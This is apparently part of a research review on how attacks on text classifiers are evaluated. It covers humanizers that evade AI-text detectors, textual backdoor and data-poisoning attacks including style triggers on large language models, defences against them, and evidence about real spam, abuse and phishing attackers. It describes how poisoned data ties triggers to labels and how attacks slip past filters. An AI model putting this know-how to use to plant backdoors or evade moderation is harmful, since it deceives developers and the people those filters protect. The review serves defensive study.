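In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) varied the quality of one kind of attack. They work for Pangram Labs, which sells a detector of AI-written text. They studied 19 "humanizers" and paraphrasers, tools that rewrite such text and often promise to hide its origin, and sorted them into three tiers by how fluent and faithful the rewrites were. GPT-4o picked the rewrite over the original 26.0% of the time for the best tier and 2.7% for the worst. They then trained some detectors on rewrites from the best tier only and others on rewrites from all three.

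| Rewrites used in training | Caught with 5% false alarms (%) | Caught at the default threshold (%) | False alarms at the default threshold (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95.74 | 73.07 | 0.27 |
| Best tools only | 98.26 | 97.47 | 3.47 |
| All tools | 98.92 | 98.93 | 6.00 |

Masrour and colleagues chose the detector trained on only the best tools because it raised fewer false alarms, but it also caught slightly less at the default threshold. When they set both detectors to the same false-alarm rate, the one trained on all the tools did as well or slightly better, though the difference of 0.66 points is within the likely error. Leaving out the poor rewrites therefore brought no clear gain in detection or robustness. The researchers report that the detector also works on tools it hasn't seen, but they don't give separate results for those tools.

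Masrour and colleagues also excluded text from base models, language models not yet trained to follow instructions, from the company's training data because its quality was noticeably lower and few people use it. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that Pangram's commercial detector and its rival GPTZero classified such text as overwhelmingly human. They also turned base models into paraphrasers that disguised machine-written text while preserving more of its meaning than other methods that evaded detection about as well. Pangram may have changed its training since 2025, so the omission may not be the cause. A developer who leaves an attack out of training because its output looks poor should still test the finished detector against it.

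## Backdoor studies: attacks designed to leave clean accuracy unchanged

A backdoor attacker interferes with training and designs the attack to leave clean accuracy unchanged, because a developer would discard a classifier that did badly on ordinary texts. An evasion attacker, by contrast, works with whatever classifier the developer built and has no reason to care about its clean accuracy.

### How poisoned data ties a trigger to a label

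Typically, the attacker adds a trigger to a small share of the training texts and gives those texts the same label, such as "positive". The rest of the data is unchanged, so the classifier learns its task normally. It also learns to label any text with the trigger "positive". When the attacker later adds the trigger to a negative review, the classifier labels it "positive".

In a clean-label attack, the attacker poisons only texts whose correct label is already the one the attacker wants, so someone checking the labels would find nothing wrong. But the classifier is less likely to learn the trigger, because it can also predict the label from the rest of the text.

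*A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways to deliver a backdoor. An attacker can publish a poisoned dataset, a general-purpose pre-trained model, or a finished classifier. People who download the dataset can read the training texts, but people who download a model can inspect only the model.

An ordinary test is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Suppose a backdoored classifier $f_p$ and a clean one $f_c$ agree on every text without the trigger, and a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary texts contain the trigger by chance. Then

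$$|A_{\text{clean}}(f_p) - A_{\text{clean}}(f_c)| \leq \varepsilon$$

If the trigger is a made-up word that appears in one text in 100,000, the backdoor can change clean accuracy by at most 0.001 percentage points. The SST-2 test set has 1,821 film reviews, so it would almost certainly not contain the trigger.

A backdoored classifier can even have higher clean accuracy than one that was not attacked. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) compared five attacks on an SST-2 classifier. Its clean accuracy was 93.0% without an attack and between 94.2% and 94.6% with one, so a developer choosing by clean accuracy would have picked a backdoored version.

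Researchers still use clean accuracy to measure stealth. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) describes it as reflecting "the stealthiness of the attack". That is true only when the developer runs the standard test and no other checks.

### From a rare word to a way of writing

Early text backdoors used a rare word such as "cf" as the trigger. Ordinary users hardly ever write it, so they are unlikely to set off the backdoor by accident, but the word looks out of place in a sentence.

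Other attacks insert a complete, neutral sentence, such as "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend". Such a sentence reads well on its own but may interrupt the surrounding text.

Later attacks rewrite the whole text so that its grammatical structure or style is the trigger, without inserting anything. In an example from You and Lowd, a syntax attack turned "routine, harmless diversion and little else" into "If it's routine, it's not there", which fits the required pattern but loses the meaning. Style attacks rewrite texts to sound like the Bible, Shakespeare or a poem. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) extends style triggers to large language models and tests them on two classification and two text-generation datasets.

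### Two observers that the usual scores leave out

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, objected that researchers evaluated backdoor attacks only by attack success rate and clean accuracy. An attack can do well on both and still be easy to notice for deployers, who can filter incoming texts, or for users, who may trigger the backdoor by accident.

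For the deployer, they built on ONION, a filter that looks for inserted words. ONION deletes each word $w_i$ of a text $x$ in turn and calculates how far the perplexity falls:

$$s_i = \text{PPL}(x) - \text{PPL}(x_{\setminus i})$$

A word that doesn't belong has a high $s_i$, and ONION removes words whose $s_i$ exceeds a set threshold. Yang and colleagues' version instead marks the 10% of words whose removal leaves the lowest perplexity. Because it compares words within the same text, it avoids the weakness of fluency scores on long reviews.

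Their detection success rate (DSR) is the share of triggered texts in which this filter finds the trigger $T$:

$$\text{DSR}(T) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\text{the filter finds } T \text{ in } x + T]\big]$$

For users, they measure the false triggered rate (FTR). Let $y_T$ be the attacker's chosen label and $S$ a natural phrase made from part of the trigger. Then

$$\text{FTR}(S) = P\big(f_p(x+S) = y_T \mid y \neq y_T\big), \qquad \text{FTR}(T) = \mathbb{E}_{S \subset T}\big[\text{FTR}(S)\big]$$

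They averaged over five such phrases for each trigger. They added the phrases to test texts instead of looking for texts that already had them, because a test set may contain too few such texts.

The table compares a rare-word attack, a sentence attack and SOS, the paper's own attack, which triggers the backdoor only when three separate words all appear. Both classifiers are BERT models. The clean score is accuracy for the film-review classifier and F1 for the classifier that detects toxic language in tweets.

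| Dataset and attack | Clean score (%) | Attack success (%) | DSR (%) | FTR (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, no attack | 93.46 | – | – | – |
| Film reviews, rare word | 93.33 | 96.33 | 99.96 | – |
| Film reviews, sentence | 93.41 | 95.97 | 0.04 | 63.85 |
| Film reviews, SOS | 93.49 | 95.66 | 1.00 | 8.35 |
| Tweets, no attack | 93.89 | – | – | – |
| Tweets, rare word | 93.98 | 99.97 | 69.60 | – |
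| Tweets, sentence | 93.94 | 99.98 | 0.00 | 88.00 |
| Tweets, SOS | 93.89 | 99.97 | 0.09 | 8.89 |

The three attacks have nearly identical results on the old scores but clearly different ones on the new scores. The filter finds almost every rare-word trigger in film reviews, but fewer in tweets because tweets already contain unusual insults. The sentence attack gets past the filter, but its backdoor often activates when it shouldn't. With the cinema sentence above as the trigger, "I have watched this movie with my friends" alone activated it 94.41% of the time.

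Misfires on this scale can still leave clean accuracy almost unchanged. Suppose a site receives a million reviews a day, one in 1,000 contains a phrase like this, and half of those are negative. With an FTR of 64%, the classifier would label about 320 of these negative reviews positive each day, but its accuracy would fall by about 0.03 percentage points.

DSR counts a sentence trigger as found only if the filter marks more than half of the trigger's words, since removing fewer may leave the backdoor working. The filter marks a tenth of the words in each text. An average tweet in the dataset has 17 words, so with a 14-word trigger added, the filter would mark about three of the 31 words and could never reach the eight required. The DSR of 0.00% therefore partly reflects the scoring rule. DSR also leaves out the words that the filter marks in ordinary texts.

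FTR includes errors that the backdoor did not cause. A clean classifier gave the attacker's label to about 6% to 7% of film reviews with the same kinds of phrases added, so SOS's FTR of 8.35% may be close to the minimum. No one tested whether users would recognise the misfires as signs of a backdoor, and users might take them for ordinary mistakes.

### Measuring poisoned texts and ranking defences

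Cui and colleagues also considered success rate and clean accuracy too narrow, and added automatic scores for the poisoned texts themselves. For stealth, they measured how much the trigger increases perplexity and the number of grammar errors. For validity, they compared the text before and after poisoning with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a program that scores similarity in meaning. Their results for SST-2 film reviews were:

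| Trigger | Change in perplexity | Change in grammar errors | Similarity to original (out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare word | +413.32 | +0.74 | 92.97 |
| Sentence | −142.00 | +0.04 | 83.78 |
| Syntax | −167.31 | +0.71 | 66.49 |
| Style | +227.68 | −2.61 | 59.42 |

They concluded that the sentence trigger was the stealthiest. Its perplexity is low probably because the trigger is a common, predictable sentence, which brings down the average for a short review. A reader might still notice it in the middle of someone else's sentence.

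The validity score helps explain why some backdoors survive fine-tuning on clean data. Cui and colleagues backdoored SST-2 classifiers, then fine-tuned them on clean, longer reviews from IMDB. This removed most of the backdoors, but the TrojanLM attack still succeeded 92.72% of the time. Its texts had a similarity score of only 7.10 out of 100, so the new label may have been correct for many of them.

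They then tested defences that clean the training data before the final classifier learns from it. BKI removes texts containing words with an unusually strong effect on the classifier. STRIP and RAP alter a text's words and check whether the prediction stays unusually stable. Their own method, CUBE, trains a classifier on the suspect data, groups the texts by their internal representations, and keeps only the largest group for each label. The table gives the attack success rate that remained after cleaning.

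| Defence | Rare word (%) | Sentence (%) | Syntax (%) | Style (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 100 | 86.08 | 77.30 |
| ONION | 29.93 | 49.78 | 89.25 | 83.37 |
| BKI | 15.79 | 33.55 | 88.49 | 81.58 |
| STRIP | 99.78 | 28.62 | 88.71 | 83.48 |
| RAP | 90.79 | 27.19 | 93.42 | 84.82 |
| CUBE | 15.90 | 24.01 | 45.61 | 22.43 |
| All poisoned texts removed | 12.28 | 15.35 | 32.46 | 29.02 |

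These results are good evidence that conspicuous attacks make a defence look more effective than it is. ONION and BKI would look useful in a test with inserted words or sentences, but neither helps against triggers based on syntax or style. CUBE does best overall because it doesn't look for individual words.

When applied to incoming texts instead of training data, ONION stopped only the rare-word attack, cutting its success rate to 20.50%. The sentence attack still succeeded 95.50% of the time. ONION also lowered the clean accuracy of a classifier with no backdoor from 91.10% to 86.77%, and RAP lowered it to 45.74% because it rejected many ordinary texts.

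CUBE's lead depends on how the attacker labels the poisoned texts. Cui and colleagues chose texts to poison at random, so many ended up with wrong labels. In *BITE*, Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022) used the same film reviews to test clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned texts keep their correct labels. CUBE did not change the success rates, which stayed at 31.5% for the style attack, 49.9% for the syntax attack and 66.2% for BITE, their own attack, which spreads its trigger over many ordinary words. They suspect that a poisoned text stands out in the classifier's internal representations only when its label is wrong.

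Their own defence removes words that occur much more often with one label than chance would predict. If $p_0$ is the share of training texts with that label, $\hat{p}$ the share among texts containing the word $w$, and $n_w$ the number of those texts, the score is

$$z(w) = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n_w}}$$

Removing words with a $z$ above 3 cut the syntax attack's success to 33.9%, but BITE still succeeded 56.7% of the time.

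### Texts that would have fooled a clean classifier

Even with every poisoned text removed from training, the attacks in Cui and colleagues' table still succeeded 12% to 32% of the time. No backdoor can explain those successes, so some of the triggered texts must be hard to classify or have changed in meaning.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into a general objection. They argue that a success counts as the work of a backdoor only if the trigger caused it, and propose the attack success rate difference (ASRD). It gives the same triggered test texts $T_p$ to a backdoored classifier $f_p$ and a clean one $f_c$:

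$$\text{ASRD} = |\text{ASR}(f_p, T_p) - \text{ASR}(f_c, T_p)|$$

The last column below is this difference for BERT.

| Trigger and dataset | Success on clean classifier (%) | Success on backdoored classifier (%) | ASRD (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare word, film reviews | 8.92 | 100 | 91.08 |
| Syntax, film reviews | 25.46 | 98.18 | 72.72 |
| Syntax, news topics | 6.02 | 94.09 | 88.07 |
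| Bible style, film reviews | 79.98 | 94.70 | 14.72 |
| Bible style, news topics | 83.27 | 97.64 | 14.37 |
| Bible style, hate speech | 89.55 | 90.67 | 1.12 |

In hate speech detection, an attacker would gain almost nothing by poisoning the training data, because rewriting a post in biblical English already fools a classifier trained on clean data. Shen and colleagues found two reasons for such results. Some rewritten texts, including 21.1% of film reviews rewritten as poetry, are unlike anything in the training data. In others, the rewriting changed the correct label, so the classifier's new answer was correct.

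The objection is much stronger for style than for syntax, but how much it matters is uncertain even for style. With the poisoned texts removed, Cui and colleagues' style attack succeeded on 29.02% of film reviews, far below the 80% to 85% that Shen and colleagues report for clean BERT classifiers across four styles. By Cui and colleagues' figures, the difference would be about 48 points for style and 54 for syntax, so the two attacks would be almost equally strong. The published descriptions don't make clear why the two teams' baselines differ so much.

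ASRD can also make a backdoor look weak because there was little left for it to do. Suppose every text that fools the clean classifier also fools the backdoored one. The share of the remaining texts that the backdoor flips is then

$$\frac{\text{ASR}(f_p, T_p) - \text{ASR}(f_c, T_p)}{1 - \text{ASR}(f_c, T_p)}$$

For Bible style, this is about 74% on film reviews and 86% on news topics, but only 11% on hate speech. The first two backdoors work quite well, although most of the attack's total success doesn't depend on them. Reporting both success rates would avoid the choice of one formula. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) uses the same control, running identical triggered samples through the backdoored and clean models.

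Shen and colleagues also propose a defence, Trigger Breaker, which shuffles the words of training texts and blends the internal representations of pairs of texts. On film reviews, it reduced ASRD from 72.72 to 17.66 points for the syntax attack and from 14.72 to 2.14 for the Bible-style attack. They report that it clearly beats ONION, but nearly all their ONION figures match the ASRD with no defence to two decimal places, so they can't be used to judge how well ONION works.

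### Inspecting the model instead of the text

Someone who downloads a classifier may want to know whether it has a backdoor before using it. One kind of detector searches for a trigger. For each possible label $y_T$, it looks for a sequence $t$ that pushes clean texts towards that label when added to them:

$$\min_t \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y):\, y \neq y_T}\big[-\log P(y_T \mid x \oplus t)\big]$$

Here $\oplus$ means joining the two sequences. If a short sequence works on almost every text, the model is suspect. Another kind of detector, a meta-classifier, learns to tell backdoored models from clean ones from statistics of their weights.

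In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) re-tested two detectors that search for triggers, PICCOLO and DBS, and one meta classifier. The three detectors recognised 69% to 81% of the backdoored models from TrojAI, a backdoor detection competition. Yan and colleagues then made their own backdoored RoBERTa classifiers for film reviews and hate speech, using rare-word, sentence and syntax triggers. They varied only how intensively each model trained on the poisoned data.

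On the hate speech dataset, this change alone cut the meta classifier's accuracy on backdoored models from 100% to 0%. Training more or less intensively than usual made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons. In some of the other six, detection could hardly get worse, because PICCOLO already missed nearly all the backdoored film-review models under normal training.

The detectors failed for different reasons. The meta classifier had learned from models trained in the usual way, whose weights differed from those of the new models. Gradients sometimes gave the trigger-searching detectors no useful direction, a problem that also weakened attacks on several image defences. In other cases, the true trigger fitted too poorly for the detector to recognise it.

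None of these changes made the trigger less noticeable to a reader or an input filter. The benchmark had overstated the detectors' performance because its models came from a narrow range of training methods, not because their triggers were crude. Yan and colleagues suggest using more varied models when developing detectors. They tested only one type of encoder, so the results may not carry over to larger models.

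*Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) points out that studies of repairs to backdoored models commonly judge side effects by overall clean accuracy, which can hide a loss of accuracy on particular labels. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, for example, allows repairs to lower clean accuracy by up to 5%. In a task with ten equally common labels, overall accuracy could fall by 5 percentage points because accuracy on one label fell by 50 points while the rest stayed the same.

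### Seven readers and ten attacks

People often check training data before developers use it. *Graph-Aware Stealthy Poison-Text Backdoors for Text-Attributed Graphs* (2026) argues that visibly broken text may not survive moderation or data cleaning, however well its trigger works. To test what readers notice, You and Lowd recruited seven students who were native English speakers to judge ten clean-label attacks on SST-2.

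Five of the attacks were existing types: an inserted sentence, a syntactic pattern, and three kinds of rewrite by the language model Llama 3 (in the style of the Bible, in the style of tweets, and in no particular style). The others were versions of You and Lowd's own attack, AttrBkd. Each version uses one stylistic feature found in one of the first five attacks, such as short, choppy sentences or old-fashioned wording.

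The students did three tasks:

- They labelled the sentiment of 220 texts, 20 from each attack and 20 unaltered.
- They compared 20 original reviews with ten rewrites of each, rating how well the meaning, grammar and style matched.
- They looked for poisoned texts among 200 poisoned and 200 unaltered ones, shown 20 to a page.

The last task gives the attack invisibility rate (AIR), the share of judgements on poisoned texts in which the reader missed the poison. The table also includes ParaScore, an automatic measure of paraphrase quality, and the attack success rate after CUBE cleaned the training data.

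| Trigger | Attack success (%) | Sentiment matches label (%) | AIR (%) | ParaScore | Success after CUBE (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inserted sentence | 95.7 | 69.2 | 22.1 | 0.939 | 95.2 |
| AttrBkd version | 72.0 | 100 | 72.1 | 0.898 | 26.0 |
| Syntax | 80.6 | 17.7 | 37.9 | 0.911 | 22.0 |
| AttrBkd version | 99.8 | 100 | 64.3 | 0.917 | 32.0 |
| Bible style | 99.6 | 86.7 | 36.4 | 0.883 | 6.0 |
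| AttrBkd version | 99.7 | 93.3 | 45.0 | 0.896 | 43.5 |
| No particular style | 10.9 | 100 | 93.6 | 0.913 | 4.2 |
| AttrBkd version | 83.3 | 100 | 76.4 | 0.905 | 20.2 |
| Tweet style | 95.9 | 100 | 54.3 | 0.884 | 0.0 |
| AttrBkd version | 97.3 | 100 | 64.3 | 0.906 | 38.9 |

The AttrBkd version was harder to spot in four of the five pairs. The exception was the rewrite with no particular style, which readers almost never noticed but which also rarely worked. Each AIR is based on 140 judgements, so differences of up to about 12 points could be chance. The improvements for Bible and tweet style are smaller than that, but those for the inserted sentence and syntax are much larger.

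Readers in real life would probably miss more poisoned texts than the students did. The students were on their guard, as in the earlier reader studies, and had partly learned what to look for from the first two tasks. Half of the texts in the search were also poisoned, whereas an attacker would normally poison only a small fraction of a dataset.

Automatic scores and human readers disagreed about two kinds of trigger. The inserted sentence got the best ParaScore, but readers found it the easiest to spot. Cui and colleagues' perplexity and grammar scores had also favoured that kind of trigger. The syntax attack had the largest fall in perplexity in Cui and colleagues' comparison, but You and Lowd's readers identified most of the texts it produced and judged that only 17.7% of them had the intended sentiment. Readers in Gupta, Yan and Ren's study also found syntax more suspicious than style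 or BITE.

Across the ten attacks, the rank correlation between ParaScore and AIR is only about 0.09. Most of the disagreement comes from the inserted-sentence attack, and without it the correlation rises to about 0.5. The change in perplexity has a correlation of about 0.48 with AIR across all ten, but with so few attacks, even that could be chance. An automatic score may be useful for comparing similar paraphrases, but it can be very inaccurate for a different kind of trigger.

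CUBE's results also differed from the readers'. It hardly affected the inserted-sentence attack, which readers caught 78% of the time, but it stopped the tweet-style attack completely. The tweet-style result also weakens Gupta, Yan and Ren's explanation for CUBE's failures, because every tweet-style text the students checked had the right label. Whether CUBE detects clean-label poison seems to depend on the trigger as well.

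Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, found similar conflicts in a study of ten backdoor attacks on image classifiers. They looked for traces in the image, in the classifier's internal representations and in its weights. Attacks that left little trace in one place often left clear traces in another, and no type of attack did well in all three. They also warn that an attack may look stealthy because the classifier never learned the backdoor, as with the unstyled paraphrases above. They recommend that researchers state where they measured stealth and not treat evading one defence as proof of it.

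### Auditing a language model's explanations

A classifier built on a language model can give reasons for its labels, which gives a defender something else to check. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, ask the model for a label and a short explanation, then measure how much of the explanation comes from the text. Their score, Groundedness Drift, is

$$D(x) = 1 - \max\{G_{\text{words}}, G_{\text{clause}}\}$$

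$G_{\text{words}}$ is the share of the explanation's content words that also appear in the text. $G_{\text{clause}}$ measures how similar the explanation's wording is to that of the closest clause in the text. If a trigger forces the label "positive" on a negative review, the model may have to generate a reason that is not in the text, and $D$ rises.

The defender needs 256 clean texts but no knowledge of the trigger. For each label, the defender uses these texts to set a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary texts. Liu and Zou then measure the attack's end-to-end success rate, as in the earlier tests of evasion filters.

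Liu and Zou tested two 7-billion-parameter models on five datasets and four kinds of backdoor. In every case, Groundedness Drift missed fewer attacks than ONION and the other detectors they tried. But the attackers in these tests had not prepared for the audit. An attacker can also train the model to give convincing explanations for its false labels. Against such an attack, Liu and Zou added further checks, such as whether the model assigns the same label when given only the passages it quoted as evidence. These checks recovered only part of the lost detection ability.

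## Evidence about real attackers: when does an attack need to be stealthy?

Someone who poisons training data has to hide the poisoned texts from whoever checks the data. A person posting abuse online may have much less to hide. The post has to get past an automated filter and people have to understand it, but it hardly matters if readers can see the alterations. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, raise this objection to research on stealthy attacks. (Some of the same researchers later built RobTest.)

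### What the attacker wants most

Chen and colleagues rank fooling the classifier, keeping the harmful meaning, and using little computation and few queries as an attacker's main goals. They rank changing the text as little as possible and keeping it fluent and grammatical as secondary goals. Chen and colleagues think an attacker would give up the secondary goals whenever they conflict with the main ones.

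They think most research gets these priorities wrong. Attack designers often set a minimum similarity to the original or a limit on odd wording, which rules out edits that real abusers would make. Many attacks also rely on confidence scores, whereas a person whose post is blocked learns only that it was blocked. Others need hundreds of queries, or tools such as a synonym database or a paraphrasing model. The point about tools is weaker now, because anyone can ask a chatbot for a paraphrase.

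They also object to the test data. All 11 attack papers in their survey used sentiment analysis, and only three included fake news or hate speech. Few people have reason to disguise a negative film review as a positive one, so success on such reviews is weak evidence of the harm an attack could do.

### Visible edits on toxic text and spam

Chen and colleagues therefore built a benchmark, Advbench, with two datasets for each of five tasks: misinformation, fake reviews, toxic text, spam and the detection of sensitive information. They attacked BERT classifiers that returned only the final label. Their own attack, ROCKET, makes crude, visible edits that anyone could make by hand. They based it partly on posts by real users and on the experience of practitioners.

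Three annotators rated how well the altered toxic texts kept their abusive meaning, from 0 (lost) to 2 (fully preserved). DeepWordBug appears twice because the researchers ran it with both a light and a heavy setting.

| Attack | Success on toxic tweets (%) | Queries per tweet | Validity on toxic text (0–2) | Success on SpamAssassin emails (%) | Success on Enron emails (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
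| TextFooler | 10.4 | 78.5 | 0.87 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| PWWS | 9.9 | 107.2 | 0.94 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8 | 139.1 | 0.35 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| SememePSO | 66.9 | 233.1 | 0.69 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| DeepWordBug, light | 56.4 | 21.4 | 1.45 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| DeepWordBug, heavy | 85.4 | 21.7 | 1.03 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ROCKET | 72.4 | 18.5 | 1.98 | 1.1 | 6.5 |

On toxic tweets, ROCKET succeeded seven times as often as TextFooler and used about a quarter as many queries. The heavy version of DeepWordBug succeeded even more often, but much of its output was no longer clearly abusive. If a validity score of 2 counts as a full success and a score of 1 as half a success, ROCKET's rate stays at about 72% and DeepWordBug's falls to about 44%. This adjustment is rough because the validity scores come from two toxic datasets and the success rates from one.

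The word-substitution attacks scored worst on validity, probably because they replace the words that most affect the classifier's decision, and in an abusive post those are mostly the words that make it abusive. In one example, PWWS replaced a swear word with "bally", which is mild and old-fashioned, and replaced "toaster" with "wassailer". Misspelling an insult, by contrast, preserves its meaning.

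TextFooler uses confidence scores to decide which words to attack, but it had none in this comparison. Its low success rate therefore doesn't show that keeping the wording natural makes attacks much less successful. A fairer test would compare ROCKET with LBA, which uses only the final labels.

Chen and colleagues also tried FGWS, the filter that replaces rare words with common ones. On toxic tweets, it detected 86% of TextFooler's successful examples, 30% of ROCKET's and 1.4% of those from the heavy DeepWordBug. Counting only attacks that fool the classifier and escape the filter, the success rate would be about 51% for ROCKET and 1.5% for TextFooler. ROCKET's edits are far easier for a reader to see than TextFooler's, but the filter misses most of them because it was built to find substituted words.

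Other filters might be better at catching ROCKET's changes. ROCKET changed an average of 1,083 characters per tweet, but the tweets averaged only 14 words, so most of the change must have been added padding. The padding lowered perplexity by 98%, presumably because repeated words are easy to predict, so a fluency filter would miss it too. But it also added about 45 grammar errors per tweet, and a simple rule against long runs of repeated words would probably catch it. An abuser doesn't have to hide the changes from readers, but still has to get past the operator's filter.

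On spam, nearly every attack succeeded about 2% of the time or less, and the best result was ROCKET's 6.5% on the Enron emails. Chen and colleagues attribute these low rates to the lack of confidence scores and to distinctive features of the spam data, on which BERT's clean accuracy was over 99%. The emails' length, about 300 words on average, probably also made them harder to attack. ROCKET also did poorly on satirical news, where it succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% for BERT-Attack. So the case for simple visible edits is strong for toxic text but doesn't extend to every security task.

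### Texts that have to convince someone

Dyrmishi and colleagues, who ran the survey of 378 readers, take the opposite view. They argue that fake news, hate speech, spam and phishing are all meant for people, so an attack has to work on readers as well as fool the classifier. They cite an altered fake news story that got past a detector but mentioned a "Donald Hobo". A reader who sees that is unlikely to believe the story. They conclude that invalid or unnatural altered texts are not relevant threats.

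This conclusion is too broad for hate speech. Their own example of a failed attack is hate speech that readers no longer recognise as hateful, which is a failure of validity. Chen and colleagues also rank validity among the first goals. The two teams disagree only about whether a text must look natural, and only slightly, since Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news get a better response if they are fluent and natural. Odd wording makes such texts less effective but may not weaken abuse.

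### Matching the constraints to the attacker

In an earlier paper, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) offered a way to settle such disagreements case by case. They objected that image researchers often justified their work on security grounds but studied attackers who didn't resemble real ones. They set out five kinds of constraint on attackers and looked for a realistic example of each.

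| Constraint | What the attacker may do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indistinguishable | Change a given item only in ways that people can't detect | No compelling example found |
| Content-preserving | Change a given item freely if its content survives | Illegally streaming a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious | Use anything that looks real to a person | Disguising a banned visitor from cameras and guards |
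| Content-constrained | Use anything that carries the intended content | Sending spam or posting prohibited images |
| Unconstrained | Use anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The examples differ in whether the people who see the attack want it to work. People watching the pirated boxing match do, so they put up with obvious cropping, while a security guard wants the attack to fail. In text, an abuser's supporters are like the boxing fans, and even the target only has to understand the insult for the abuse to work. The recipient of a phishing email is closer to the guard, because the attack fails if they become suspicious. A phishing email therefore has to satisfy two of the constraints, conveying its content and looking genuine.

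Stealth may still help an attacker when it isn't required, and Gilmer and colleagues don't deny this. An attack that is harder to notice may be easier to deny, or may work for longer before the defender reacts. But an attacker has to weigh these advantages against the drawbacks of stealth, and may still go ahead with a more visible attack if stealth isn't possible.

They also question the usual setup, in which the attacker has to alter a random text from a dataset. A spammer can write a new email instead. Every attack on spam in Advbench started from an existing email, so the low success rates there don't show that a spammer would fail.

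An attacker who is free to choose the text may not need to alter anything. If a classifier misses a share $e$ of harmful messages, and the attacker writes $n$ different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - (1 - e)^n$$

if the errors are independent. The BERT classifier of toxic tweets had a clean accuracy of 95.7%. If it misses 4.3% of abusive tweets, someone who writes 20 of them has a 58% chance of getting one through. None of the 20 contains any trace of tampering. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and it makes errors on ordinary text a security problem in their own right. A defence that lowers clean accuracy can make this attack easier. The method doesn't help someone who needs to send one particular message.

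### What practitioners see

Real attackers seem to rely mostly on simple methods. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the company's detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found decades-old evasion tricks.

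They acknowledge that they can't prove attackers never use gradients. An attack that nobody noticed would not be in an incident database, so this kind of evidence is weakest for the stealthiest attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients, in this case against network intrusion detection systems, but it relies on the earlier paper and adds no new evidence.

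Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's multi-layer system for detecting spam. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries. The system uses deep learning mainly in the last layer, which few events reach. It combines results from different layers and doesn't respond immediately, so an attacker can't easily tell which change made a difference. An attack that fools a single BERT classifier would get past only part of such a system.

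The money and effort an attack requires influence whether people choose it, and the number of queries only partly measures them. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their own expertise. A real attacker might well prefer the faster method. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences and found only three that gave a cost in dollars and none that counted human effort.

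Apruzzese and colleagues say that attackers get by with simple tactics, so security practitioners have not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. This is reasonable for attacks that need gradients but less reasonable for evasion in general, since the 9,000 uncertain pages show that simple methods already create work for the people running these systems.

### How much does a suspicious reader cost a phisher?

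Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, showed 470 people screenshots of websites and asked whether each site was genuine. All participants saw some genuine pages. Half also saw ordinary phishing pages, and the others saw phishing pages that had evaded a detector. The researchers made some of the evasive pages, and the rest came from real phishers who had beaten a commercial detector.

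| Phishing page | Recognised as phishing (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 51 |
| Altered with typing errors | 85 |
| Altered in three other ways | 50–56 |
| Made by real phishers to evade detection | 63 |

The three other alterations were a row of small images at the bottom, a visible password and a new background image. A background image changes far more of the page than a typing error does, but only 4% of the comments the researchers analysed for those pages mentioned it. Readers seem to treat bad spelling as a warning sign and mostly ignore changes to the design, so a more visible change does not always look more suspicious.

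These figures support Dyrmishi and colleagues in part. Typing errors made a page much less convincing, but 15% of the judgements still took it for genuine. Let $v$ be the chance that a page gets past the detector and $g$ the chance that a person who sees it is fooled. The share of attempts that succeed is then

$$\text{yield} = v \times g$$

An ordinary phishing page has a $g$ of 0.49, but the researchers' detector caught 98% of such pages, so the yield is only about 1%. A page with typing errors that always got past the detector would have a yield of 15%. An attacker can therefore still gain from odd wording if it is the only way past the filter. But a new background image leaves $g$ at about one half, so typing errors would have a higher yield only if they got past the detector more than three times as often. Yuan and colleagues tested only pages that had evaded their detector and don't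 report how often each alteration worked, so we can't calculate which has the higher yield.

All the values of $g$ would probably be higher outside a study, because these participants, like those in the earlier reader studies, were on their guard. The difference between the real phishers' pages and the ordinary ones is also less certain than it looks, because the phishers' pages imitated only eight of the 15 brands in the study.

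### Recent evidence from email

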